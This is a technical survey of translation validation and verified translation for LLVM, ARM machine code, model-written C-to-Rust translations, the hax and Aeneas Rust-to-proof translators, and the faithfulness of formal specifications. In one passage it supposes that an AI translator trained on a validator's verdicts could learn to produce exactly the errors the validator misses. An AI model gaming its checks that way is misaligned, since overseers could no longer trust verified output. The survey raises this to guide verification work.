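Alive2 compares LLVM IR before and after an optimization, without help from the compiler. It unrolls each loop a fixed number of times, so that only the start and end of a function need matching, and sends the resulting formulas to the Z3 solver. It makes a series of small queries instead of one large one. For example, it checks whether the target can have undefined behaviour where the source has none, whether it can return poison where the source doesn't, and whether the two leave memory in compatible states. Smaller queries are easier for the solver and produce more helpful error messages.

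Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite and found 121 violations of refinement. Fifteen came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. Of the rest, 43 came from optimizations that go wrong when a value is undef, and 17 involved memory. The team reported 47 bugs that LLVM's developers didn't already know about, and 28 of these had been fixed by publication. Lee, whose thesis appeared two months later, gives the number of reports as 54.

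The test suite contained many bugs even though it almost always passes, because its tests compare the optimizer's output with the text that a developer expected. If the developer misunderstood the rules, the test passes only when the output contains the same mistake.

One bug was in an optimization of the sum of four signed 8-bit numbers. The source adds them from left to right, while the optimized version adds the first to the third and the second to the fourth, then adds the two results. Both versions treat overflow as poison. With the numbers 100, −100, 100 and −100, the source's running totals are 0, 100 and 0, all within the range of −128 to 127. The optimized version computes $100 + 100 = 200$, which overflows. The fix was to remove the no-overflow flag from the optimized code, so that the intermediate sums wrap around and the total is 0.

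### Errors in the definition

Alive2 can report a violation when the optimizer is not at fault, because its formulas are one interpretation of LLVM IR's official definition, which is written in English. That document was vague about what happens when LLVM's select instruction, which picks one of two values depending on a condition, is given a poison value. Lopes and colleagues list at least five possible meanings and found several of them in use in different parts of the compiler. Each part could be correct under its own interpretation, yet together they miscompiled real programs. Proofs about single optimizations could not fix this, so the developers had to agree on one meaning, then change the document and any optimizations that disagreed with it.

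Lee describes a case in which the LLVM developers changed the document rather than the compiler. A compiler can mark a function argument as never null. Under the document's rules, passing null to such an argument was undefined behaviour, the most severe kind of error. But LLVM added the mark to pointers that could be poison, and poison may turn into any value, including null. The optimizer could therefore introduce undefined behaviour into a program that had none. Lee and his colleagues proposed that a null pointer should count only as poison here, and the developers accepted this. By the time of the 2021 paper, the work on Alive2 had led to eight patches to the definition.

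Some disagreements had no good solution. Floating-point arithmetic has many bit patterns for "not a number", and the compiler's developers had not settled whether converting one of these patterns to a floating-point value and back should preserve it. Either answer made some existing optimizations incorrect. Alive2 had to assume one answer to check anything, so its results on this point depended on an assumption the developers had not agreed on.

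Pnueli's method assumes that the semantics of both languages are known. Much of the value of validation for LLVM has come from showing that its semantics weren't known. The same is likely to happen with any language whose rules exist only in prose.

### Machine code

Alive2's checks stop at LLVM IR. Another million lines of LLVM code turn that IR into machine code and perform many more optimizations. In *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025) built arm-tv to check this stage for 64-bit ARM processors, which are in most phones. They built it with developers of safety-critical software in mind, who often keep one compiler version for a product's whole life because they know that version's bugs.

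The tool compiles a function to ARM code, translates the ARM code back into LLVM IR, simplifies the result with LLVM's own optimizer and uses Alive2 to compare it with the original. Translating back takes care because ARM defines the results of some operations that LLVM IR leaves undefined. Dividing by zero on an ARM processor, for instance, returns 0. A faithful translation of a single ARM division therefore needs nine LLVM instructions, most of which test for the undefined cases. Berger and his coauthors tried several existing tools for this step and found none that handled such differences correctly.

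Between April 2022 and July 2025, the arm-tv team found 45 miscompilations, and LLVM's developers have fixed 39 of them. The team found most of them by running arm-tv on randomly generated or randomly altered programs. None came from SPEC CPU 2017, a standard collection of realistic software, which suggests that ordinary code seldom triggers these bugs.

One of these bugs was potentially serious because the compiled code could overwrite unrelated data. An LLVM instruction replaces one element of a 16-byte vector, and if the index is above 15, the result is poison, a useless value that harms nothing else. The compiler turned this into an instruction that wrote a byte to memory at the given index without limiting the index. After the fix, the compiled code reduces the index modulo 16, so it may still change the wrong element but never writes outside the vector.

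A validator can also report correct behavior as a bug. LLVM's rules required the compiler to expect a one-bit argument extended to 32 bits by copying its sign, while ARM's document required the first eight bits to be filled with zeros. No document specified which rule took precedence. One mode of the compiler followed only the LLVM rule, while another mode and arm-tv combined the two, so arm-tv reported the first mode as wrong. After discussion, the developers decided that the first mode had been right and changed the second mode and arm-tv.

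arm-tv is designed more for finding bugs than for proving their absence. Under the inclusion rule, a proof needs the back-translated program to have every behaviour of the machine code. But arm-tv runs an optimizer on that program before checking it, and an optimizer is allowed to remove behaviours. There is usually little to remove, since machine code is mostly deterministic. However, arm-tv deliberately fills unused registers with arbitrary values to expose code that wrongly relies on them, and an optimizer may replace an arbitrary value with a convenient one. The optimizer is also part of the trusted base, and bugs in it caused a few of the tool's alarms. Berger and colleagues write that they would have built the tool inside a proof assistant if they had wanted to verify it.

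### Rust code written by a model

An optimizer changes a program in small steps that its developers understand, whereas a language model may restructure it completely. In Kim and colleagues' November 2026 study, a model wrote all 519 translations, and a tool called R2C2 checked them. The C programs are small, averaging 13.3 lines with a maximum of 154, but many contain loops, recursion or arrays.

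C and Rust also store the same data differently. A C function may receive a list as a pointer and a separate length, while a Rust vector keeps the pointer, the length and the total capacity together. R2C2 relates both to an abstract list and compares what the programs do to that list. One AI agent decides which arguments correspond, and another writes the part of the Rocq proof that is specific to the program. The rest of the proof is the same for every translation, so the researchers wrote it in advance.

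R2C2 was compared with two earlier tools, VERT and RustAssure, on the same translations. VERT converts the C program to Rust mechanically and compares the result with the model's version, using random tests and a search that follows each loop for up to 14 iterations. RustAssure executes the C program and the model's version symbolically, with arrays of 100 elements, and compares the formulas for their results.

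| Outcome | R2C2 | VERT | RustAssure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the translation | 486 | 158 | 147 |
| Reported a difference | 26 | 132 | 74 |
| No result | 7 | 229 | 298 |

R2C2's advantage is larger than the first row shows, because its acceptances are proofs that cover executions of any length, while the other tools' acceptances cover only some of the possible executions. But only three of the 26 differences R2C2 reported were real errors in the translation.

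In one of the three cases, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of $2^{32} + 3$ characters the stored length is 3, so the C program processes three characters, whereas the Rust program goes through the whole string and crashes. In the other two cases, when the computer runs out of memory, the C allocation function returns a null pointer, whereas the Rust version stops the program. Many people would call the Rust behaviour acceptable, and the researchers note that they could change their model of memory so that allocation never fails. Neither VERT nor RustAssure produced a valid counterexample for any of the three.

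VERT also reported differences in 120 translations that R2C2 proved correct, and none of the differences was genuine. In 65 cases, VERT had called the functions with impossible inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. In 32, it required equality where refinement was enough, for example when the C program had undefined behaviour and the Rust program stopped with an error. The other 23 came from VERT's preparation of the programs, which sometimes replaced 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones.

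Validating a translation cost $2.91 on average, but the range was wide. Half the validations cost $1.09 or less, while the most expensive, for a program with three nested loops, cost $44.31 and took over five and a half hours. To test the method on real software, the team translated a 312-line C image-compression library. Validating the function that reads images took 12.6 hours, and validating the one that writes them took 7. Validation is cheap compared with an expert's labour, but it is far from ready for routine use on large systems.

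The success rate is also partly due to preparation. The researchers chose the permitted inputs for each program by hand and wrote models of the library functions that these programs call. Other programs would need more models, and R2C2's results depend on models of Rust's library that have not been proved correct.

### What validators miss

A checker that unrolls loops a fixed number of times misses any error that needs more iterations. Lopes and colleagues tested Alive2 on 36 randomly chosen, publicly reported LLVM bugs, and it found 29. One of the seven it missed appeared only after about $2^{16}$ iterations, and another involved an infinite loop, which Alive2 doesn't support. Raising the limit helps only up to a point, because the formulas grow and the solver runs out of time or memory. Fewer tests passed as the limit rose. The tool by Kwon and colleagues accepts no loops, and arm-tv inherits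 Alive2's limit. R2C2 avoids the limit because its proofs relate two loops however long they run, but a person or a program has to find the relation.

Alive2 missed the other five bugs because it assumed that calling another function never changes a local variable, even if that function has access to the variable's address. Validators rely on many such simplifications, and they leave out whole features. In 2021 Alive2 supported 54 of LLVM's 258 general-purpose built-in operations. It treats an unsupported operation as if it could do anything, and it doesn't report violations that depend on this assumption. Developers appreciate the lack of false alarms, but it means that when Alive2 reports no bug, this is only weak evidence that the translation is correct.

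In tests on whole applications, Alive2 could check only a minority of the optimizer's changes. When Lopes and colleagues compiled five programs, including the database SQLite, the optimizer changed about 24,000 functions or versions of functions. Alive2 validated 22 percent of these changes and found 84 to be wrong. Over half involved unsupported features, and most of the rest timed out. Berger and colleagues have since given Alive2 a model of memory suited to machine code and made it fast enough to use. In arm-tv, only 3 percent of functions from LLVM's test suite now time out, but 40 percent of those from SPEC still do.

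Some of Alive2's simplifications, such as an assumption about which half of the address space local variables occupy, could hide errors. Lee considers them reasonable because the compiler is not malicious, but says that this may not hold in every context. This caveat matters more for AI translators than it did for compilers, because a model that has learned from the validator's verdicts might tend to produce the particular errors that the validator overlooks, while an ordinary compiler has no such tendency.

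A validator also can't detect errors introduced before it receives the two programs. Alive2 compares two versions of LLVM IR, so if the compiler mistranslated the original C into LLVM IR, both versions contain the same mistake. It also misses errors from later stages of compilation. Kwon and colleagues extended the comparison from LLVM IR through WebAssembly, a portable code format for browsers, to the internal form of Chrome's compiler. They found a bug in LLVM's translation to WebAssembly that no comparison within LLVM IR could have revealed.

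R2C2 has this weakness on both sides, because it compares the LLVM IR that ordinary compilers produce from the C and the Rust. This explains its 23 false alarms. In each, the C program had undefined behaviour for some input, mostly from integer overflow, so any Rust behaviour on that input would have been acceptable. But the C compiler had replaced the undefined behaviour with something specific, and the Rust program did something else. These errors are harmless, since they only cause R2C2 to reject correct translations.

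The way R2C2 handles undef carries more risk. Its semantics doesn't include undef, so before the proof the tool replaces it with poison in the C program and with zero or null in the Rust program. Using poison can add behaviours to the source, while using zero or null can remove behaviours from the target, and both changes make refinement easier to prove. Kim and colleagues argue that this is safe in most cases if the translation uses only safe Rust, the part of the language that prevents memory errors, because safe Rust code never reads a variable before it has a value. They also reviewed the compiled programs by hand and found no case in which the replacements affected the result. That review covers 519 small programs, and any others would need their own review or a proof.

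Comparing the C source directly with the final machine code would remove the need to trust the compiler. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein did this for the seL4 kernel in 2013. *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* describes how they translated both the C code and the ARM binary into logic, then used Isabelle and a solver to show that the binary refines the C. The kernel is small and uses only a subset of C. Kim and colleagues leave source-level comparison of C and Rust to future work because existing formal semantics for the two languages describe behaviour in different terms.

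## Where translators from code to proof languages change the meaning

Klaus and colleagues translated Rust code into Lean with two tools, hax and Aeneas. Neither tool has a correctness proof like CompCert's or a validator that compares its output with the Rust program, so anyone who relies on the Lean proofs also relies on the translator. The inclusion rule requires the Lean translation to have every behaviour of the Rust program.

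### From Rust to F* and Lean

Cryspen, a company that develops cryptographic software, maintains hax, which translates Rust programs into proof languages. Its most mature output language is F*, a programming language whose checker turns claims about a program into formulas and sends them to the Z3 solver. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes how the translation works. First, hax takes the program from the Rust compiler in an early internal form called THIR, which is still close to the source code. It then runs 35 phases in sequence, each of which removes a language feature, such as mutable variables, references or loops. For example, a loop that adds up a list becomes a call to a library function that passes the running total from one step to the next. Finally, hax prints the result as F* code. A Rust `u8` becomes an integer between 0 and 255, and F* requires a proof that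 the result of every ordinary addition fits within its type's range.

A proof about the F* code applies to the Rust code only if hax's translation phases, the F* libraries and the programmer's annotations are all correct. hax tracks which language features remain after each phase. This guarantees that the output has the right form, but not that it has the same meaning. The libraries declare 113 operations, about 19 percent of the model of integers, without defining them. Annotations let a programmer exempt a function from checking, replace its F* version by hand or add facts without proof.

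Aeneas starts from MIR, a later compiler form that spells out steps the programmer left implicit, such as cleaning up a value that is no longer needed. A companion tool, Charon, extracts the MIR. Rust's ownership rules prevent the rest of a program from using a piece of data while one part can change it, so Aeneas can turn a function that changes its argument in place into one that returns a new value. A translated function has three possible results: "ok" with a value, "fail" if the Rust program would stop with an error, and "div" if it would run forever.

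Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, illustrate this with a function simplified from ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that should withstand quantum computers. The function finds the remainder of $x$ on division by 3329 without dividing. It computes

$$q = \left\lfloor \frac{1290168\,x}{2^{32}} \right\rfloor, \qquad r = x - 3329\,q,$$

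where 1,290,168 is $2^{32}/3329$ rounded up. For $x = 5000$, $q$ is 1 and the remainder is 1671. The Lean version performs the same operations, but the function returns "fail" if any of them overflows or goes below zero. Ho and colleagues prove that for every $x$ below 6,658 the function returns the correct remainder and does not fail.

They used this method on 16,700 lines of Rust from SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows, and from experimental additions to it. Their results depend on the Rust compiler, Charon, Aeneas, Lean's kernel and two Lean proof tools that run compiled code. They also depend on hand-written descriptions of some library functions and processor instructions.

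### Five demonstrations against hax

*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines hax's phases, libraries and annotations for semantic gaps and sorts the gaps into three classes. "Translation infidelity" is a phase distorting the program's meaning. "Unverifiable trust boundaries" are operations that the F* libraries declare without stating what they compute. "Specification gaming" is using annotations to insert unproved facts.

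Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate these gaps. To be included, each program had to compile as valid Rust, and hax had to translate it without errors or warnings. The F* model had to diverge from the Rust program in a way that compromised security, and functional tests had to miss the problem. He then ran F*'s full check on all five translations.

| Program | What was missing in F* | Full check | Repair |
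|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | A usable termination measure for the loop | Failed | State a measure |
| ML-KEM sampling | A measure, and a definition of loops that can return early | Failed | Supply both |
| ML-KEM remainder | The arithmetic of release builds | Passed | Offer a model with wrapping arithmetic |
| Ed25519 key preparation | A proof of an assumption | Passed | Prove the assumption |
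| ChaCha20 encryption | A definition of bit rotation | Passed | Define rotation |

Kobeissi treats some of the five as more serious than others. He says the F* model actively diverges from the Rust code for ML-DSA, ML-KEM sampling and Ed25519. For the ML-KEM remainder, the divergence depends on how the program is compiled. For ChaCha20, the model is faithful but too incomplete to prove what matters.

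Of the five programs, only the Ed25519 one has a bug. The other four are correct, but for each, F* either can't prove some important property or can prove it only under conditions that it doesn't enforce on outside callers. So F* accepted wrong code in only one of the three passes.

### Loops about which F* can prove nothing

To prove that a loop ends, F* needs a measure, a whole number that can't go below zero and gets smaller with every pass. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax uses the constant 0, so F* has to prove that $0 < 0$, which is false.

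Kobeissi's first example is the signing loop of ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The signer computes a candidate signature from random-looking numbers and the secret key, and discards it if any entry is too large, because such candidates reveal something about the key. The Rust code does this correctly, but F* cannot use the loop's body to prove anything about the resulting signature when the measure is 0.

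Cryspen described this default before Kobeissi did. In Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* (2025), a tutorial about computing greatest common divisors, F* rejects a loop without a measure and prints an error. The tutorial explains that the default "always fails", and adding one line fixes the error. Cryspen's *Verifying a while loop in Hax/Lean* (2026) shows the same failure in Lean, where two of the four conditions to prove are $0 < 0$.

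Kobeissi attributes the two failed checks to an unrelated limitation of F*'s solver, but judging by the tutorials, F* should have rejected both loops anyway because of the measure. A default that makes proofs fail is inconvenient but safe, unless people skip the check. Symbolic Software reports that projects using hax put modules with such loops on a list that F* accepts without full verification. A module on that list can end up in a "verified" library even though F* has proved nothing about its loops.

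Users can also easily skip the check by accident. The 2025 tutorial first runs F* in a "lax" mode to see whether it can find all the files it needs. This run ends with the message "All verification conditions discharged successfully", which F* also prints after a full check. The build script stores the result and keeps it when the user switches to full checking, so the tutorial tells readers to delete the stored results by hand.

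A day after submitting the paper, Kobeissi added a variant of the ML-DSA example in which the loop's test is the wrong way round. F* gives no warning here either. But a standard signature checker would reject some of the resulting signatures, so ordinary tests would reveal the error, and the variant doesn't meet his fourth criterion.

Kobeissi's second loop is from ML-KEM. It reads pseudo-random bytes three at a time, makes two 12-bit numbers from each group and keeps those below 3329 until it has enough. His version can also return early, and hax translates loops that do this into a library function that has a type but no definition. So even with a good termination measure, F* could not prove that every number kept is below 3329.

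Ho and colleagues verified SymCrypt's version of this loop with Aeneas and proved that it ends, using an argument by Barbosa and Schwabe. It would have been easy to prove only that the loop either runs forever or returns valid numbers, but then every theorem about code that uses the loop would have needed the same qualification. The loop's bytes come from a hash function that repeatedly applies a permutation to a 1,600-bit state. Repeating a permutation of a finite set always leads back to the starting point, so the bytes eventually repeat, with an astronomically long period. Each period includes the initial state, which contains 43 groups of three zero bytes. Each group gives two zeros, which the loop accepts because they are below 3329, so it must fill its 256 places within a few periods. An AI agent wrote the 1,400-line Lean proof in less than an hour.

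### Overflow that stops the model but not the program

When a Rust addition overflows in a debug build, the program stops with an error. In a release build, which is what companies normally ship, the result wraps around by default. Both hax and Aeneas translate ordinary arithmetic according to the debug rule, with Aeneas returning "fail" on overflow.

The remainder function above shows the difference. For $x = 2{,}173{,}836$, the formula gives $q = 653$, which is one too many because $653 \times 3329 = 2{,}173{,}837$. The subtraction should therefore give $-1$. The function fails in Lean, and a debug build stops, but a release build continues with $2^{64} - 1$ as the remainder, behavior that the Lean model doesn't include.

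This doesn't refute Ho and colleagues' theorem, which covers only $x$ below 6,658. A proof that a function never fails also covers release builds, since the two kinds of build differ only after an overflow. If the calling code is also verified, the checker ensures it respects the limit. Kobeissi's example, a remainder function of the same type, has a correct precondition and goes wrong only if unverified code calls it with numbers outside the limit. He says such callers exist, but the fault then lies more in the conditions premise than in the translation.

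Theorems of the form "if the model returns a number, that number is right" need more care, because they hold trivially whenever the model fails. Aleph proved one such theorem for Klaus and colleagues, that a function's result never exceeds the permitted maximum. When a subtraction inside the function would go below zero, the model fails, but a release build continues with an enormous number. The release build's result still stays within the maximum because the function's last step caps it. A similar theorem about a function without that step would be true of the model but false of the program that people run.

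Keeping the exact sizes of numbers in the model also helps find bugs. While verifying FrodoKEM, another key-exchange algorithm, Ho and colleagues found a bug in a function that compares two lists. The function should return 255 if the lists are equal and 0 if not, but it shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so bits that should have disappeared remained in the result. After the fix, Aeneas's proof tools verified the function automatically.

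### Assumptions that become facts

hax has an annotation called `assume!`. In Rust it does nothing. In F* it adds a fact that the checker accepts without proof.

The Ed25519 signature scheme sets certain bits of a secret key to fixed values before using it, and one of those bits must be 0. Kobeissi's example sets that bit to 1, and the next line assumes that it is 0. From that point on, F* accepts every claim about the function, because anything follows from a contradiction. If $P$ is true, then "$P$ or $Q$" is true for any $Q$, and if $P$ is also false, $Q$ must be true.

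According to Kobeissi, signing and then checking a message still works, and only a test that looks at the prepared key directly would reveal the bug. The second claim seems too strong. Testing against the published Ed25519 test vectors should also reveal the bug, because they list the public key for each secret key, and a wrongly prepared secret key gives a different public key.

He suggests that hax should use Z3 to check whether each new assumption contradicts the facts already available in F*. That would catch this example, but a false assumption can be consistent with all of those facts. For example, the encryption algorithm ChaCha20 rotates the bits of 32-bit numbers by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. At the time, hax's F* library declared rotation without defining it, so F* could establish only that the result was a 32-bit number. Someone could have assumed almost any false statement about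 one particular rotation without creating a contradiction.

The missing definition also means that F* accepting the ChaCha20 code doesn't show that its rotations are correct. F* would have accepted the code with rotations of 15, 11, 7 and 6 places, which would give a weak cipher. Standard test vectors would expose that mistake, and Kobeissi's code passes them because its rotations are correct.

Rotation is easy to define. Rotating a 32-bit number left by $n$ places means shifting it left by $n$, shifting the original right by $32 - n$ and combining the results. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (2026), published about eight weeks after the paper, lists a concrete definition of left rotation for F* among the changes.

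### The dispute and the later changes

Kobeissi also says that hax gives real verification for loops over a fixed range, arithmetic with stated limits and operations on arrays with known positions. F* has to prove that each ordinary addition and multiplication stays in range. He confirmed by experiment that F* rejects a function whose body violates its stated result. Klaus and colleagues cite his analysis and used hax only for these kinds of code.

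He says that he notified the maintainers before publication, and that changing the loop default would take one line. Cryspen does not appear to have published a reply to the April paper. It did reply in February, after Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) reported defects in its libcrux library. As quoted in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), the company wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code", and that it would like to know if its tools had introduced any. The April paper doesn't contradict that, because Kobeissi wrote all five programs himself. They show what could get past hax, but they aren't evidence that Cryspen shipped faulty code.

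Kobeissi has a commercial interest, because a month after the paper his company, Symbolic Software, released an encryption library that competes with Cryspen's hpke-rs. Symbolic Software's *hpke-ng* (2026) reports that the library was faster in 103 of 126 comparisons with hpke-rs and one other rival. This is a reason to be careful with his more sweeping judgements, but less so with the technical findings, because his code and the F* output are public and Cryspen's own tutorials confirm the loop default.

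Later in 2026 Cryspen released hax 0.4, whose new Lean translation uses Charon and Aeneas instead of the 35 phases. The F* translation still uses the phases. According to Cryspen's *Core-models* and the release notes published with it, hax 0.4 also reports an error for some specifications it cannot translate, which earlier versions silently dropped. That older behaviour was arguably worse than anything in Kobeissi's table, since a programmer could write a requirement and never learn that it had not been checked.

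### Declined code and wrong code

hax's F* translation stops with an error when it reaches Rust's `loop` construct, and the user has to rewrite the code. This takes time but misleads nobody. A translator that produces a plausible translation with a different meaning is much more dangerous, yet by the usual measure, the share of code translated, that translation is a success.

*A Trust Ledger and an Execution Check* (Singavarapu and Bhatt, 2026) describes a translator from C to Lean that leaves a labelled placeholder, called a hole, in place of anything it does not translate. In SQLite, a widely used database program, 5,222 of the 8,602 functions counted (60.7 percent) have no holes, but only 2,134 (24.8 percent) also make no direct calls to functions outside the translated set. A report that gave only one "success rate" could mean either figure.

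Neither figure measures correctness. In C, a character in single quotes is a number, but the translator turned it into text. A number never equals text, so a loop that counted the letter x returned 0 for every input. After the repair, the loop returned 3, 2 and 0 on three test inputs, the same as the compiled C program. On a smaller set of 3,560 SQLite functions, the translator left 5,033 holes both before and after the repair.

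Another error involved C's do-while loop, which runs its body once before testing whether to continue. The translator produced a loop that tests first, so a C program that should have returned 1 returned 0 in Lean, again without a hole. In a third case, the translator passed extra arguments to functions like `printf` by the rules of Python, which it also supports. Lean now rejects such calls instead of giving wrong answers.

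Even the total of 8,602 omits functions that the parser fails to recognise. Singavarapu and Bhatt checked small hand-written programs against a C compiler, but they have not run the SQLite translation against SQLite itself, so nobody knows how many of the 5,222 functions without holes are wrong.

Language models make the same kind of mistake. *ForTress* (Dai, Liu et al., 2026) studied the translation of scientific software from Fortran to Python. Fortran's rounding function ANINT rounds halves away from zero, so 2.5 becomes 3. The obvious Python replacement, `np.round`, rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. The difference is easy to miss in tests because the two functions agree on numbers that aren't halves, such as 2.25, and on some halves, such as 1.5. In Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for simulating materials, the difference changed all three components of a calculated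 dipole from −4 to 4. On 50 pieces of code that used ANINT or a related function, Claude Opus 4.6 made 46.5 mistranslations on average, and the newer Opus 5.5 made 34.5.

Their system turns each translation decision into a fixed rule, and a model then tries to prove or refute the rule in Lean. Lean's kernel accepted a refutation of the `np.round` rule, with 2.5 as the counterexample, and then accepted a proof of the repaired rule. They audited 188 rules or parts of rules, and 121 of these have proofs. Of those 121, 31 were proved after a counterexample led to a repair.

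The proof for the repaired rounding rule is about exact real numbers, though, while Python uses floating-point numbers of limited precision. The difference matters for another translation that Opus 5.5 proposed, which adds 0.5 and rounds down. For the largest floating-point number below 0.5, the addition rounds up to 1, so the answer is 1 instead of 0. In exact arithmetic the formula is correct for every positive number, so the same type of proof, limited to positive inputs, would have succeeded despite this error. The repaired rule gives the right answer in this case, but the Lean proof doesn't guarantee it.

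### Running source and target on the same inputs

Singavarapu and Bhatt found the character and do-while errors by running the translated code. Most Lean functions produced by Aeneas can also be run. For SymCrypt, Ho and colleagues write tests in Rust, translate them together with the code and run them in both languages. To handle special processor instructions, they modelled 122 low-level operations as ordinary Rust code, which they could compare with real processors, and described another 11 only by assumptions.

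Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, did this on a larger scale. They had an AI agent solve 2,356 programming problems in Rust, translated the solutions into Lean with Aeneas and compared the outputs on every reference test. Every step succeeded for 2,045 problems (86.8 percent). The remaining cases are not all translation errors, because a program was also excluded if the Rust code failed its tests or a tool could not process it. They say their proofs are about the Lean programs and would remain correct even if Aeneas had made a mistake. Their evidence that the Lean and Rust programs behave alike comes from the tests.

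Cryspen tests its models of Rust's standard library in a similar way. The models are simplified versions of library functions, written in Rust, and Cryspen compares each one with the real function on many generated inputs. Once a week, a tool makes small deliberate changes to the models to see whether the tests fail. This showed that the tests for functions such as `min` and `max` were weak when both arguments are equal. Some tests also run in Lean after translation, which can reveal errors in the translator. So far, the models cover about 20 percent of the items in 35 of the core library's 55 modules.

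Comparing outputs would have helped with only some of Kobeissi's examples. The F* versions of ChaCha20 and ML-KEM sampling call undefined functions, so they could not have run, and that would have alerted someone. The remainder function would have shown a difference only if the tester had used a release build and numbers outside the limit. In the Ed25519 example, the Rust and F* versions set the same wrong bit, so their outputs would have matched. The false assumption affects only the proof, so comparing outputs would not have revealed it.

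### Starting from a lower level

Kobeissi considers two of the gaps he lists fundamental to hax's design, though neither has been demonstrated. hax removes references early, and it doesn't model the cleanup code that Rust runs when a value goes out of scope, such as code that wipes a secret key from memory. He thinks fixing either gap would require starting from MIR, as Aeneas does.

One disadvantage of MIR is that the compiler has already chosen a type of processor and discarded code meant for others by the time it produces MIR. For one proof to cover all processor types, Charon has to run the compiler once for each type and merge the results. Another disadvantage is that the proof relies on the part of the compiler that produces MIR being correct, although anyone who runs the compiled program relies on that too. Translating from a lower-level language than MIR would bring in more of the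 compiler's decisions, and such decisions caused R2C2's false alarms with LLVM IR.

Translating from a lower-level representation of the code doesn't solve the other problems either. Aeneas treats overflow as a failure, as hax does. Engineers have to write models by hand for library functions it cannot translate and for functions that use raw pointers or concurrency, which it does not support.

### Publishing what is assumed

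A list of assumptions is the best remedy for cases like the Ed25519 example, where the error is in something nobody proved. A single Lean command produces part of this list by printing every axiom a theorem depends on. Ganguly and colleagues accept a proof only if all of its axioms are on an approved list. In the SymCrypt project, AI agents that write proofs need a person's approval to change specifications or axioms.

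Such a list is useful only if people can read it and judge each item. Checking 113 undefined operations is a lot of work, which is a good reason to replace as many as possible with definitions. The labels also have to be stable, because a relabeled hole can be mistaken for a repaired one. After one change to the SQLite translator, the number of holes with a certain label fell from 46 to 15, but 16 of those 31 holes were still there under a more accurate label.

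A list also cannot include mistakes that nobody has noticed. The mistranslated character was neither an assumption nor a hole, so even a complete list of assumptions and holes would not have included it. For errors like this, Singavarapu and Bhatt propose keeping both the correct result and the old faulty translation as a permanent test. Each of their three tests is about 40 lines long, and the build fails if the error comes back.

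## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A validator can compare a C program with its Rust translation because both languages have rules that people can write down exactly, which English lacks. A specification written from an English requirement, or a Lean statement written from a textbook theorem, is faithful if it means the same as the original. No checker can settle that alone, because checkers accept only formal statements. If a model first translates the English into logic for the checker, that translation is another formalization, and somebody still has to decide whether it is faithful.

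Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, attempt a mathematical definition. A sentence $N$ can have several good formalizations, so they imagine a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}_N$ over all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as versions of $N$. A candidate $F$ is then $\varepsilon$-faithful if

$$\Pr_{I \sim \mathcal{D}_N}\big[\,F \leftrightarrow I \text{ is provable}\,\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

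They acknowledge that nobody can write $\mathcal{D}_N$ down. The definition also has a flaw that they don't discuss. If $F$ and $I$ are both proved theorems, each provably implies the other, because the proof of an implication doesn't have to use its premise. By this standard, $1+1=2$ is a faithful version of Pythagoras's theorem. Equivalence is more informative for statements that hold in some situations and fail in others, such as traffic rules, because a solver can look for a situation where one version holds and the other fails. For theorems, researchers still rely on experts' judgement.

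### Ways to get a statement wrong

Mohammad and Sheikh illustrate several errors with the extreme value theorem, which textbooks often state as "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its endpoints. A faithful Lean version assumes that the set $K$ is compact and nonempty and that $f$ is continuous on $K$, and concludes

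$$\exists x \in K\ \ \forall y \in K\ \ f(y) \le f(x).$$

The textbook sentence omits "nonempty" because mathematicians take it for granted, and a translator can easily omit it too. The formal statement is then false, because the empty set is compact and every function on it is continuous, but it has no element $x$ at which $f$ could reach a maximum. Lean still compiles the statement, which shows only that its syntax is valid and its types match.

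People tend to discover this error when they try to prove the theorem and fail. Mohammad and Sheikh worry that other proofs will come to rely on statements like this one. In Lean, a proof can rely on such a statement only if someone has assumed it as an axiom or written "sorry" in place of its proof.

Swapping the quantifiers is more dangerous. The statement

$$\forall y \in K\ \ \exists x \in K\ \ f(y) \le f(x)$$

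asks only that for each $y$ there be some $x$ where $f$ is at least as large. Choosing $x = y$ always works, so the proof takes one line and has nothing to do with maxima. A prover would succeed immediately, and a pipeline that kept whatever it could prove would file the result as the extreme value theorem.

Contradictory hypotheses make a theorem empty. If a theorem assumes both $x > 1$ and $x < 0$, no number satisfies its hypotheses, so it holds whatever its conclusion is. The false assumption in Kobeissi's Ed25519 program had the same effect. One remedy is to find an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, which shows that the theorem isn't empty, although it may still apply to far fewer cases than intended.

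The definitions in a library can also change what a statement means. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's translation of a simple fact about square matrices: if a nonempty set of them contains the product of any two members and the inverse of each member, it also contains the identity matrix. The textbook means matrices that have inverses. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, gives every matrix an "inverse" and uses the zero matrix when no inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every hypothesis of the Lean version but doesn't contain the identity. The Lean code looks just like the textbook sentence, so only someone who knows this convention would see the problem. Three human reviewers gave the translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

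In software, the most common worry is a conclusion that is too weak. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that no number in the output be larger than the next one. The empty list has no two numbers to compare, so it meets the requirement, and a program that always returns an empty list passes verification. Obvious repairs are still too weak, as the input [3, 1, 3] shows:

| Requirement on the output | A wrong output it accepts |
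|---|---|
| Sorted | [ ] |
| Sorted, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Sorted, same length, and made up of the same numbers | [1, 1, 3] |
| Sorted, and every number occurs as often as in the input | None |

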